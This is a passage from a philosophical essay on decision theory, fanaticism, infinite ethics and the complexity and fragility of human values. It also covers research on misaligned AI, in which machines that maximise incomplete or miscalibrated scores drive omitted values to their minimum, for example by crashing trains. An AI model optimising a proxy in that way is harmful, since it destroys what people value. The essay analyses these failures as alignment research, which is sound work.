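The risk-weighted maximiser must also decide whether to judge her choices one at a time. Offered 10,000 independent gambles of this kind, she would refuse each one and create 10 million units for certain. But if she judges the gambles as a package, she expects about ten wins and, using the same formula, values the package at roughly 16 million. An expected value maximiser doesn't face this problem, because her expected total is the same either way.

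Buchak argues that agents can't reason from their values to a decision without settling their attitude to risk, even if they settle on expected utility. This attitude could instead be included in the description of the outcomes, but that would just move the extra information from the decision rule to the utility function. For example, winning nothing after turning down a sure thing could be worse than simply having nothing, because of the regret. Buchak rejects this approach as a general account of her theory. Strict hedonists also can't use it if nobody feels any regret, since they think the two outcomes are equally good.

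There may be many more options than Buchak's original theory allows. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, lets the weights become infinite, so that the worst outcome can take priority over all others. An agent with this rule would refuse the gamble above no matter how large the prize was. It would also refuse a 99.9999% chance of two million units, because the worst outcome would still be zero.

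### Tiny chances of enormous value

The maximiser with r(p) = p² refuses a 0.1% chance of two million units but would accept the same chance of anything over a billion. Her rule therefore only raises the payoff she requires before she will give up a sure thing for a small chance of a larger gain.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid such bets. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so they will almost certainly die that night.

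A theory can respond to this in three ways:

- It can be **reckless**, and give up any sure thing for a tiny enough chance of a large enough finite prize.
- It can be **timid**, and at some point refuse to accept a slightly lower probability for any increase in the prize.
- It can deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first.

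Expected value and Buchak's rule are both reckless if there's no limit to how good an outcome can be. With r(p) = p², each swap multiplies the ticket's value by 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98, so a risk-averse agent who follows Buchak's rule would also make all 50,000 swaps.

One timid approach is to ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Ten happy years could unfold in billions of slightly different ways, so even if their total probability is 50%, each way could fall below the threshold and we would have to ignore them all. They suggest ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. But then creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Someone also has to choose the threshold.

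Others accept recklessness, which they usually call fanaticism. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible, so it has the higher expected value. Wilkinson's intuition is that funding it can't be the better choice, but he argues, without assuming expected value theory, that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

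Part of Wilkinson's argument relies on the principle that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. Suppose Ann would never give up saving 1,000 people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number, but would give up saving one person for the same chance of saving 10³⁰. Multiplying the values in the second choice by 1,000 gives a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10³³. Ann would now choose the certain option, which violates the principle. She could avoid this by refusing to give up even the smallest certain benefit for such a small chance, but Wilkinson argues that her choices would then be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability.

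Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, gives a different argument, limited to rescues. One person is stranded on a small island and four are on a large one. A captain is certain to reach the small island if she heads there, but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose nobody knows who is on which island. Each person then has a 3/15 chance of being rescued if the captain heads for the small island and a 4/15 chance if she heads for the large one, so the large island is better for everyone. Learning the names of the people on each island shouldn't change which choice is better, because it doesn't matter who is saved.

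The same reasoning applies to the 0.1% gamble if the units are people to rescue. Suppose 1,000 people are on one island and 2,000,000 on the other. Each person has about a 0.05% chance of rescue if the rescuer heads for the small island, and about a 0.1% chance if the rescuer heads for the large one. The risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p² therefore favours the plan that is worse for everyone, which seems a serious problem for using the rule to count lives saved. But someone who particularly wants to avoid a disaster in which nobody is rescued could reply that these individual chances leave out how closely people's fates are linked. Kowalczyk's argument also covers only people who already need rescuing, while a pleasure maximiser would mostly create new minds.

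Our intuitions against long shots may not be reliable. Wilkinson cites evidence that jurors are just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Kowalczyk is more sympathetic to the intuitions. If an expert estimates a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people, a tiny margin of error could put the expected number saved anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so we should be unsure whether the gamble beats saving one person for certain. This explains our hesitation, but an expected value maximiser would still take the gamble if errors in both directions are equally likely, because she would still expect to save 1.25 people.

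Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timid theories give too much importance to distant places. Creating far more happy lives with a far higher probability should be better than creating fewer with a lower one, whatever happens in a galaxy we can't affect. They show that timid theories sometimes imply otherwise. The objection is based on separability, the general principle that if X is better than Y, then X plus some distant events is better than Y plus the same events.

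Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that separability leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives matters. In lottery W, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, creating 2 lives if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer each time, so W is better than either. A bonus coin determines how X and Y line up with W:

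| Bonus coin | First heads | W | X | Y | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Toss 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Heads | Toss 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Tails | Toss 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tails | Toss 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

By separability, running W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than running X here and Y there. But the two plans always create the same number of lives. Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false, since weaker versions of separability still support it. He thinks every consistent view in this area is very strange.

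### Causal and evidential decision theory

Expected value also leaves open which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory uses the probability that an act would bring about each outcome. When the agent compares her options, she holds fixed anything she can't affect, such as what happened yesterday. The fact that an act is a sign of something good gives her no reason to choose it unless the act helps to cause that good.

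Evidential decision theory evaluates an act using the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs it. An act can therefore rate higher because it is evidence that something good is true, even if the act has no influence on whether it is true.

The theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In a version with lives at stake, an agent can take either a sealed box alone or both the sealed box and an open box, which contains medicine for 1,000 people. The sealed box contains medicine for 1,000,000 people if a predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. The predictor has already filled the sealed box or left it empty, and its predictions are right 99% of the time.

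An evidential utilitarian expects to save 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 people if she takes only the sealed box, and 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 if she takes both, so she takes only the sealed box. A causal utilitarian reasons that nothing she does now can change what is in the sealed box. Whether it is full or empty, taking both boxes saves 1,000 more people, so she takes both. The two want the same thing and agree about the predictor's record, so a better definition of well-being wouldn't settle their disagreement.

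### Adding up an infinite world

Infinite worlds cause problems even when there is no uncertainty. Suppose the world contains infinitely many happy lives, each worth +1, and infinitely many unhappy ones, each worth −1. If we count them in pairs, one of each, the total stays at 0. If we count two happy lives for every unhappy one, the total grows without limit, and if we count two unhappy lives for every happy one, it falls without limit. Each method eventually counts everyone, because neither kind runs out, but the results differ, so the sum has no definite value.

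In "Infinite Ethics", Bostrom argues that if the world already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, a finite change, such as preventing a famine, doesn't change either total. A theory that compares only totals therefore implies that nothing we can do makes the world better or worse.

One repair is to pick a place, draw a sphere around it and add up the lives inside. One world is better than another if its total eventually stays ahead as the sphere grows. Preventing a famine then counts as an improvement, because every large enough sphere contains the people saved. But the ranking depends on where people live. Suppose there is an endless row of planets, with one person on each, alternating between happy and unhappy. If a happy life counts as 1 and an unhappy life as −1, the total never gets above 1. If the same people move so that there are two happy planets for every unhappy one, the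 total grows forever. The second world therefore counts as vastly better under this rule, although nobody's life has gone any better. A utilitarian who thinks everyone counts equally wherever they are will find that hard to accept.

Another repair uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that behave much like ordinary ones. If N is an infinite number of happy lives, N + 1 is larger than N, so saving one person improves the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists proposals for utilities of this kind. To use them, we still have to put the lives in some order. Even then, an alternating row of happy (+1) and unhappy (−1) lives adds up to 0 if its infinite length is even and 1 if it is odd, and nothing about the lives determines which. Mathematicians can prove that a complete and consistent set of such choices exists,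 but the proof doesn't produce one. So a utilitarian who relies on hyperreals may have no way to write down her full theory.

These repairs share a deeper difficulty. Two worlds might contain the same infinite group of people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the first, everyone with an even number is happy and everyone else has a neutral life. In the second, only the multiples of four are happy, and everyone else has a neutral life. The first world is better for persons 2, 6, 10 and infinitely many others, and worse for nobody, so it seems better. But each world contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many neutral ones, so swapping who has which life would turn one pattern into the other. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the worlds are equally good. A complete theory has to reject one of these two principles, at least for infinite groups.

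Kowalczyk describes a similar conflict about rescuing people from an infinite row. In each case, the two plans save the same number:

| Probability | First plan saves | Second plan saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Person 1 | Person 2 |
| 2/9 | Persons 1–2 | Persons 3–4 |
| 4/27 | Persons 1–4 | Persons 5–8 |
| 8/81 | Persons 1–8 | Persons 9–16 |

The table continues forever. If only the number of people saved matters, the plans are equally good. But the first plan is certain to save person 1, whom the second never saves, and it gives everyone else twice the chance of rescue. Person 2, for instance, has a 2/3 chance under the first plan and a 1/3 chance under the second. So the principle that made the large island better for everyone conflicts with the idea that it doesn't matter who is saved.

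Expected value can also break down when every possible payoff is finite. In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins 2 if this takes one toss, loses 2 if it takes two, wins 8/3 if it takes three, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to about 0.69. But the same terms add up to about 0.35 if we put two negative terms after each positive one, and other orders can give any total. The Altadena game pays one unit more in every case, so it's clearly better, yet neither game has an expected value.

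Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two gambles by averaging the difference between them in each case. This makes the Altadena game better than the Pasadena game by exactly one unit. Easwaran also develops the approach for risk-weighted utility. However, a comparison can depend on which outcomes of the two gambles occur together. W creates one more life than a version of X that uses the same coin tosses, so Colyvan's rule ranks W higher. If X depends on the bonus coin as in Russell's table, the differences have no definite average and the rule can't rank W and X, even though both versions of X have the same probabilities.

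### Whose complexity this is

Any agent that acts under uncertainty needs a decision rule. A paperclip maximiser has to decide whether to risk 1,000 paperclips for a 0.1% chance of two million, and it needs a way to compare worlds if there are already infinitely many paperclips. Someone who cares about truth, beauty and freedom faces the same kinds of problems. If the same rules would serve a pleasure maximiser and a person equally well, they add the same complexity to the description of each one's values.

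In an earlier invented example, defining pleasure took a million bits and describing human values took four million. If the rules for risk and infinity add 1,000 bits to each description, the difference is still three million. In a language with a ten-bit word for pleasure, the extra bits reduce the ratio between the two from about 300,000 to about 3,000, but only because we added the same number to both. Adding the rules of chess to both could have the same effect. So the problem of infinity, one of the examples in the 2011 argument, doesn't make human values any less complex by comparison.

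A critic might reply that most people don't share utilitarians' problem with infinity, because they don't add up everyone's well-being without limit. Someone who cares only about her family and friends has few people to consider, even in an infinite universe. Or her concern might fade with distance, so that each person counts half as much as the one before. If nobody's well-being is above 1, the total can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is 2. In both cases, she can add up well-being without using hyperreals or growing spheres.

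But she would then need a different rule, for how quickly her concern fades. Many people also care about strangers and think a famine is just as bad if it happens far away. They can face the utilitarian's problem even if they value many things besides pleasure. Wilkinson notes that tiny chances of enormous value cause trouble for average utilitarians, egalitarians and people who give priority to the worse off. Beckstead and Thomas point out that adding equality or perfection to a theory doesn't automatically limit how good an outcome can be. An impartial person with Frankena's whole list of values would have to compare infinite amounts of freedom and friendship as well as pleasure.

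The choices therefore cancel exactly only if both agents can use the same rules. If a person's values avoid infinite sums, the pleasure maximiser may need a long rule that the person doesn't, and the gap in complexity between them shrinks by the length of that rule. Nobody knows how long the rule would be, because no method of ranking infinite worlds has satisfied all the principles utilitarians want to keep. But the gap could grow if people's attitudes to risk are too irregular for a formula like r(p) = p², and we count those attitudes among their values. A pleasure maximiser could use plain expected value, while a faithful description of a person might have to include her dislike of long shots and her exceptions to it, such as buying lottery tickets.

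## How much one changed choice changes the ranking

The 2011 comment claimed that changing a single choice in a consequentialist theory leads to dramatically different preferences, but gave no worked case. We can test the claim on three small worlds:

- World A has 100 people, each with a well-being of 10.
- World B has 1,000 people, each with a well-being of 2.
- World C has 100 people at 14 and another 50 at −2, whose lives contain more suffering than happiness.

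The table shows how the worlds score on the total view and on three rivals that each differ from it in one choice. The last rival multiplies negative well-being by ten before adding it to the total.

| Theory | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,300 | B, C, A |
| Average view | 10 | 2 | 8.67 | A, C, B |
| Critical level of 3 | 700 | −1,000 | 850 | C, A, B |
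| Total view, suffering counts tenfold | 1,000 | 2,000 | 400 | B, A, C |

The four theories give four different rankings, and the average view reverses the total view's ranking. So the comment was right about these worlds, though milder changes would have left the total view's ranking the same. If suffering counted three times as much instead of ten, the ranking would not change, because C falls below A only when the weight is more than 4. A critical level of 0.5 doesn't change the ranking either, while any level above 6 gives the same ranking as the average view.

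### Sensitivity and complexity

The sensitivity of a theory to a choice is how much its recommendations change when we change only that choice. We can measure it by counting the pairs of worlds that swap places in the ranking. Moving from the total view to the average view swaps all three pairs here, adding a critical level of 3 swaps two, and weighting suffering tenfold swaps one.

Another way is to ask how much someone loses, by her own standards, if a machine follows the changed theory. A total utilitarian whose machine maximises the average gets World A, which she values at 1,000, instead of World B, which she values at 2,000. If the machine weights suffering tenfold, it still picks B and she loses nothing, even though its ranking differs from hers. Someone who believes in a critical level of 3 would do worse with a machine that follows the total view, because it would create B, which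 she thinks is worse than an empty world.

Neither measure indicates how long a theory is. Adding one minus sign to a program that ranks worlds by total pleasure reverses the entire ranking but barely changes the program's length. So the large disagreements among utilitarian theories aren't evidence that any of them is complex.

Sensitivity does affect how precisely we have to state a theory. Any critical level from 1.2 to 5.9 gives the same ranking of the three worlds, so a rough figure is good enough. If the ranking depended on the tenth decimal place, we would need to state all ten places, but they would still add very little to the theory's length.

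### Leaving out one value

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, goes further and argues for the fragility thesis. He imagines a mind that has almost all of our values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might choose to replay one experience endlessly. A second mind becomes its own experience machine, and feels as if it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the third mind is possible.

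He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, but not every omission. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's expected value.

One objection is that any intelligent agent would seek novelty, because trying new things helps it get what it wants. Yudkowsky replies that most maximisers would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best option they had found, whereas humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. This seems right for an agent with little left to learn, but one that still faced rivals or unsolved engineering problems might have practical reasons to keep exploring for a very long time.

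A hedonist needn't see the endless replay as a disaster. If the experience feels just as good every time, the result may be close to the best possible world by hedonist standards. Human values are therefore sensitive to novelty in a way that hedonism isn't, but this doesn't show that they take much longer to describe, since a rule against repetition might be fairly short.

A hedonist would lose everything if she wrongly thought that her machines were conscious. She could also lose nearly everything by choosing the wrong view about copies. If identical experiences count only once, even when they are repeated over time, an eternity of replays contains no more pleasure than the original experience.

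### When a small mistake is a catastrophe

Yudkowsky relies on imagined cases, but other researchers have proved related results. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who wants more of several features of the world but has limited resources. A machine then maximises a score that leaves out some of these features. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If any resources were still supporting an omitted feature, the machine could increase its score by moving them to a feature the score includes.

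How bad this is depends on how the features combine and how low they can go. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the value of the world is x + y, the best option is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A machine that maximises happiness alone produces 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a serious loss, but the world still has 64% of its possible value. If the world started with 2 units of each, the machine has improved it slightly.

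Either of two changes to the example makes the same mistake catastrophic. If we multiply x and y instead of adding them, the machine's world is worth nothing, while the best one is worth about 11. If we still add them but let beauty fall to −10, the total drops to about −5.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more general theorem about when an incomplete score leads to unlimited losses. Neth objects that the theorem guarantees these losses only if some omitted feature can fall low enough, so it doesn't show that real cases are catastrophic. The theorem's main condition also excludes every theory with a limit on how bad things can get, even though an incomplete score can do harm under those theories too.

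*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers machines whose objectives include all the right features but may trade them off at the wrong rates. Such a machine will increase one feature whenever it can do so without reducing another. But it could still end up with any of the combinations where no such increase is possible, including the one that people like least. In the paper's restaurant example, a machine whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. In Neth's additive example, however, every such combination is worth at least 4.25, so a wrong exchange rate can't lose more than 36% of the possible value.

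In another of their examples, a machine controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. If the machine gets only the last number wrong, valuing the crash at 1, it will crash the trains.

Cross and colleagues prove something similar for worlds that can vary continuously. Suppose we test a machine by requiring its scores to be very close to ours in all but a tiny fraction of cases. However strict we make the test, some machine passes it and still ranks our worst world highest. They construct such a machine by adding a thin spike to our own scores at the worst world. They say this spike isn't particularly natural, and that they have shown only that such machines can exist, not how likely they are.

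Errors that are small everywhere are much less dangerous. If a machine's score for every world is within 0.05 of ours, it can overrate the world it chooses by at most 0.05 and underrate the best world by at most 0.05, so its choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best. This limit doesn't apply to the spike, which is an enormous error in one small region.

The harm from a spike also depends on how hard the machine searches. Suppose one option in a million has a spike. A maximiser is certain to choose it. Cross and colleagues recommend research on alternatives such as quantilisers, which pick at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one. A quantiliser that used the top 1% would choose the spike once in 10,000 times. So Yudkowsky's claim is most plausible for an agent that optimises very hard and makes large errors about a few unusual worlds.

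### How easily a good future could lose most of its value

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply the idea of fragility to the whole future of civilisation. They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if it is as good as a coin toss between that best feasible future and near-term extinction. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half the value of the best feasible one.

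They start with what they call a common-sense utopia, in which 100 billion people are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. They then list mistakes that could cost most of the possible value even in a society where everyone gets what they want, including these:

- **Population.** On the total view, a small population of very happy people misses almost everything. On a critical-level view, a vast number of happy but very short lives could be worse than nothing.
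- **Digital minds.** People might own them as property, or give them votes and soon lose control of society to them.
- **Well-being.** People might fill the universe with machines in constant bliss when friendship and achievement matter too, or spend the resources on rich human lives when only bliss matters.
- **Space.** The first to reach other stars might claim them all. Some environmentalists would object to settling them under any system.

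The list also includes diversity, equality, discount rates, decision theory and infinite value. Several of these are choice dimensions from earlier sections. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no answer is safe on every reasonable moral view, and that a society is unlikely to achieve what is best without aiming for it. They don't conclude that the future will probably go badly, because people might deliberately work out what is best and pursue it.

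They suggest that one flaw could do so much damage because the value of the future may be a product of several factors. The factors 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.01 have an average of 0.80, but their product is 0.01. In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Their published figures match a model with five factors. The mean is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, a quarter of futures score above 0.034, and one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

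We can work out how many futures are mostly great from a formula. With five factors, the chance that the product is greater than x is

1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = ln(1/x).

Half of 0.48 is 0.24, and about 1.6% of futures score at least that much. This compares them with the 99.9th percentile, which is less demanding than the 99.99th percentile in the essay's definition. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the essay's online summary, drew a comment asking whether anything important happens among the very best 0.01% of futures. In the toy model, the choice of comparison matters a lot. This table shows the share of futures with at least half the value of each standard, first if we multiply the five factors and then if we average them:

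| Standard | Factors multiplied | Factors averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile | 1.6% | 69% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.6% | 62% |
| Perfect score on every factor | 0.08% | 50% |

The choice to multiply factors rather than add them matters most. If we add them, a future that does badly on one factor can make up for it on the others, and most futures are mostly great. The total view gives some reason to multiply, since total well-being is the number of people times their average well-being. It's less clear that we should multiply different kinds of goods. A world without art would be poorer, but few people would say its friendships were worthless.

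The result also depends on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might be more likely to get population ethics right too. In the extreme case that all five factors are always equal, the share of mostly-great futures rises from 1.6% to 13%. The model also assumes that a factor is as likely to be near 0 as near 1. If no factor could fall below 0.9, the product could never fall below 0.59, and every future would be mostly great.

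Finally, the result depends on the number of factors. Compared with the 99.9th percentile, 17% of futures are mostly great if there are two factors and 0.4% if there are ten. In the most substantial criticism of the summary, a commenter argued that if value is a product of very many factors, we'll get most of them wrong whatever we do, and the future will be an extreme failure. There would then be more to gain in the cases where value is robust. MacAskill agreed if there are 100 factors, but not necessarily if there are five, though neither number comes from evidence about what makes futures valuable.

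The toy model is highly sensitive but not complex, since its formula just multiplies five numbers together. The small share of mostly-great futures doesn't imply a long description either. If we numbered a long list of random futures from the model, the first mostly-great one would almost always be among the first 300, so nine bits would be enough to identify it. As with the choice dimensions, any real complexity would be in the definitions.

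### Bounded and unbounded value

Moorhouse and MacAskill also have an argument that doesn't rely on multiplying factors. They call a moral view fussy if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely without deliberate effort, perhaps less than 1% likely, and easygoing if it implies that a wide range of futures are nearly as good as the best. By these definitions, the toy model is fussy if we use the 99.99th percentile but not the 99.9th.

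Views also differ in whether value has a limit. On an unbounded view, there is always a possible world that is better by any amount you like. The main example is a linear view, on which twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

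Filling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either if a few uses of resources were far better than the rest. To support this, they cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This seems like weak evidence about the pleasures of minds nobody has built, but the argument from the number of galaxies doesn't depend on it.

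On a bounded view, the value of a world can't exceed some fixed limit. Suppose the value of a universe with x units of good is x/(x + 1,000), which approaches 1 as x grows. If the universe starts with no units, the first 1,000 achieve half of the maximum, so the view seems easygoing. But if distant civilisations have already created a million units, adding two more is worth almost exactly twice as much as adding one, so the view is linear in practice and therefore fussy.

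To avoid this, the limit must apply only to the difference that humanity makes. We must also decide whether to apply it to good and bad things separately or to the balance between them. Suppose that we can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 units of good and nothing bad. Using x/(x + 1) for both good and bad gives:

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
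| On the balance | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

If we count goods and bads separately, a small amount of bad greatly lowers a future's value, because extra good soon stops making up for it. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, using one part in 10²² of all resources for something bad, or about one star system in the reachable universe, could be enough to stop a future from being mostly great.

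Using the balance of good and bad gives an easygoing view with an odd result. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star could take the future from worthless to mostly great. A commenter on the summary proposed avoiding this by multiplying average well-being by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly. One extra utopia would then barely change the average. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem and said the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed such a view. But he objected that it still has to apply only to humanity's own contribution, breaks separability, and could make human extinction look good.

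Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right, but they reject these views mainly for their strange implications, and linear views have strange implications too. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. So they make a reasonable case that many views are fussy, but a weaker case for rejecting the rest.

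### Where rival theories agree

Utilitarians who disagree about all this often give the same practical advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the main accounts of well-being currently lead to fairly similar recommendations about how to improve people's lives. Money, education and health tend to make people happier, help them get what they want, and support things like knowledge and friendship. A hedonist and a preference utilitarian could therefore agree to support the same hospital, and their agreement wouldn't show how much their theories differ.

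The theories rank outcomes differently when someone can design new minds, because it would then be possible to create beings that are blissful but have no friends or knowledge, or beings that get everything they want but feel hardly any pleasure. Similarly, the total, average and critical-level views of population agree about the many ordinary decisions that don't change the number of people, but they could disagree completely about how to fill an empty galaxy.

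The claim about dramatically different preferences is therefore true of rankings that cover every possible world, but much less true of the choices utilitarians have faced so far. Their agreement about hospitals offers little reassurance to someone who wants to give a powerful maximiser one of their theories, because the maximiser would have options that no hospital donor has had.

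## How complex human values are, and what preference models show

Natural selection favours genes only for increasing inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of an organism's genes reach later generations, including the copies its relatives pass on. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why evolution didn't produce animals whose only goal is inclusive fitness. Such an animal would eat because it had worked out that starving prevents reproduction, and would give up sweets as soon as they reduced its fitness. It wouldn't need a separate drive to be curious, because it could learn that investigating things tends to be useful.

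Yudkowsky's answer is that brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal can't foresee that eating sugar in autumn will build the fat it needs to survive the winter and mate in spring. But if apples taste good, it can learn to find more of them. When humans later became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding, such as food, sex and status, and eventually invented contraception. Yudkowsky describes this as one goal that "splintered into a thousand shards of desire".

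This story makes it likely that many different things reward people. It is weaker evidence that people value many different things, because each reward could work by producing pleasure. Apples, sex and status would then be three ways to get pleasure. The shards may also have a lot in common. A drive to protect one's children and a drive to protect one's siblings could use the same mechanism with different triggers, in which case one description of both would be much shorter than two separate ones.

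Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* argues against the idea that all human values reduce to pleasure. He says that a mother doesn't love her daughter because she has worked out that doing so serves some other goal. He says the same of the love between men and women, and concludes that these are all different values. He is surely right that the mother doesn't reason her way to love. But someone could value both chess and swimming because she enjoys them, without deriving either value from the other.

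### Testing whether one value reduces to another

In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky describes people who think they have found the one goal a superintelligent machine needs. One of them might propose complexity and, when asked what would happen to a mother's love, reply that family relationships are complex, so the machine would encourage them. Yudkowsky answers that a machine built to maximize complexity would look for whatever was *most* complex, and would have no reason to stop at families. He also thinks that anyone who recommends complexity because it would protect parental love values the love itself. To defend complexity as the only value, that person would have to say that the love would be worth less if it were simpler.

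Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on complexity of value applies a similar test to Frankena's list of eighteen goods. To find out whether we value freedom only as a means to happiness, we have to ask whether a powerful agent that wanted only happiness would still choose freedom after considering all the other ways to produce happiness. Showing that freedom makes people happier isn't enough. Suppose a unit of resources adds 2 units of happiness when spent on freedom and 50 when spent on stimulating people's brains. The agent may promote freedom if it can't stimulate brains, but if it can, it will spend everything on stimulation and create a world of extremely happy brains with no freedom. If that world seems to lack something, we value freedom for its own sake.

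The test exposes the mistake of treating two things as one value because they usually go together, which can be easy to make. But its result depends on what we think of the final world, and a hedonist may think that world lacks nothing. The test also doesn't deal with overlap. Frankena lists truth separately from knowledge and true opinions, and happiness separately from pleasures and satisfactions. An agent that maximised knowledge would produce true opinions however powerful it was, because having a true opinion is part of knowing something. So the list probably contains fewer than eighteen separate values.

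### One value or many

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes a long debate about whether all values reduce to one. Monists think they do, and pluralists think that several values are basic. Monists can still accept that friendship, knowledge and beauty are all good. G. E. Moore, for example, thought that many different things share a single property of goodness in different amounts.

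Pluralists often appeal to regret. Suppose someone rightly skips a concert to look after a sick friend, and still regrets missing the music. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argue that monists can't explain this, because it makes no sense to regret choosing more of the same thing. Thomas Hurka replies with a choice between giving one person five units of pleasure and giving another person ten. Giving the ten is better, but we can reasonably regret that the first person gets nothing. The encyclopedia objects that this isn't a *moral* loss if only the total matters. Still, Hurka shows that people could feel regret even if pleasure were the only value, so regret is weak evidence for pluralism.

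A monist can say that everything on Frankena's list is a source of well-being. This has the advantage of explaining why friendship is on the list and, say, owning an even number of spoons isn't. Patricia Marino objects that an explanation with fewer principles isn't better if there really are several values.

How much shorter the monist's answer makes the description of human values depends on what well-being is:

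- **Pleasure.** The values are then as simple as the definition of pleasure, and the ways in which friendship or knowledge produce pleasure are just facts about psychology. But a powerful agent with these values would drop friendship as soon as it found a better source.
- **A list of goods, such as health, achievement and friendship.** "Well-being" is then a short name for the list, and a full description is as long as it was before.
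- **Getting what one wants.** The encyclopedia imagines someone who wants hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge, and ranks them differently in different circumstances. "Give her what she wants" is a short rule, but it leaves out the ranking, which has to come from her.

Pluralism doesn't guarantee a long description either. A list of 18 goods with short definitions and a weight for each would still be a simple set of values. A bigger source of complexity may be the way goods combine. Ruth Chang argues that adding pleasure to a life may not improve it, even if nothing else changes, because the life could become unbalanced. If each pair of goods can have its own effect, we need 153 numbers in addition to the 18 weights. If every combination has its own effect, we need 262,143 numbers in total, or about 2.6 million bits at ten bits each. Nobody has shown that human values are this irregular, but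 we would have to add many more goods to the list to get as much complexity.

### The Moral Machine

These arguments rely on what people think about imaginary worlds. Psychologists have instead collected large numbers of moral judgements and looked for patterns in them. The largest such study, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through an online game. Each session presents 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car is about to crash and the player chooses between two outcomes with different victims.

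The dilemmas vary nine factors. Five describe the characters: whether they are humans or pets, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. The other four are how many characters there are, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. Awad and colleagues estimated how much each factor changes a character's chance of survival, averaged over the other factors. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young rather than old raised a character's chance of survival by 49 percentage points, which means that players spared the young about 75% of the time if the young and the old were always on opposite sides.

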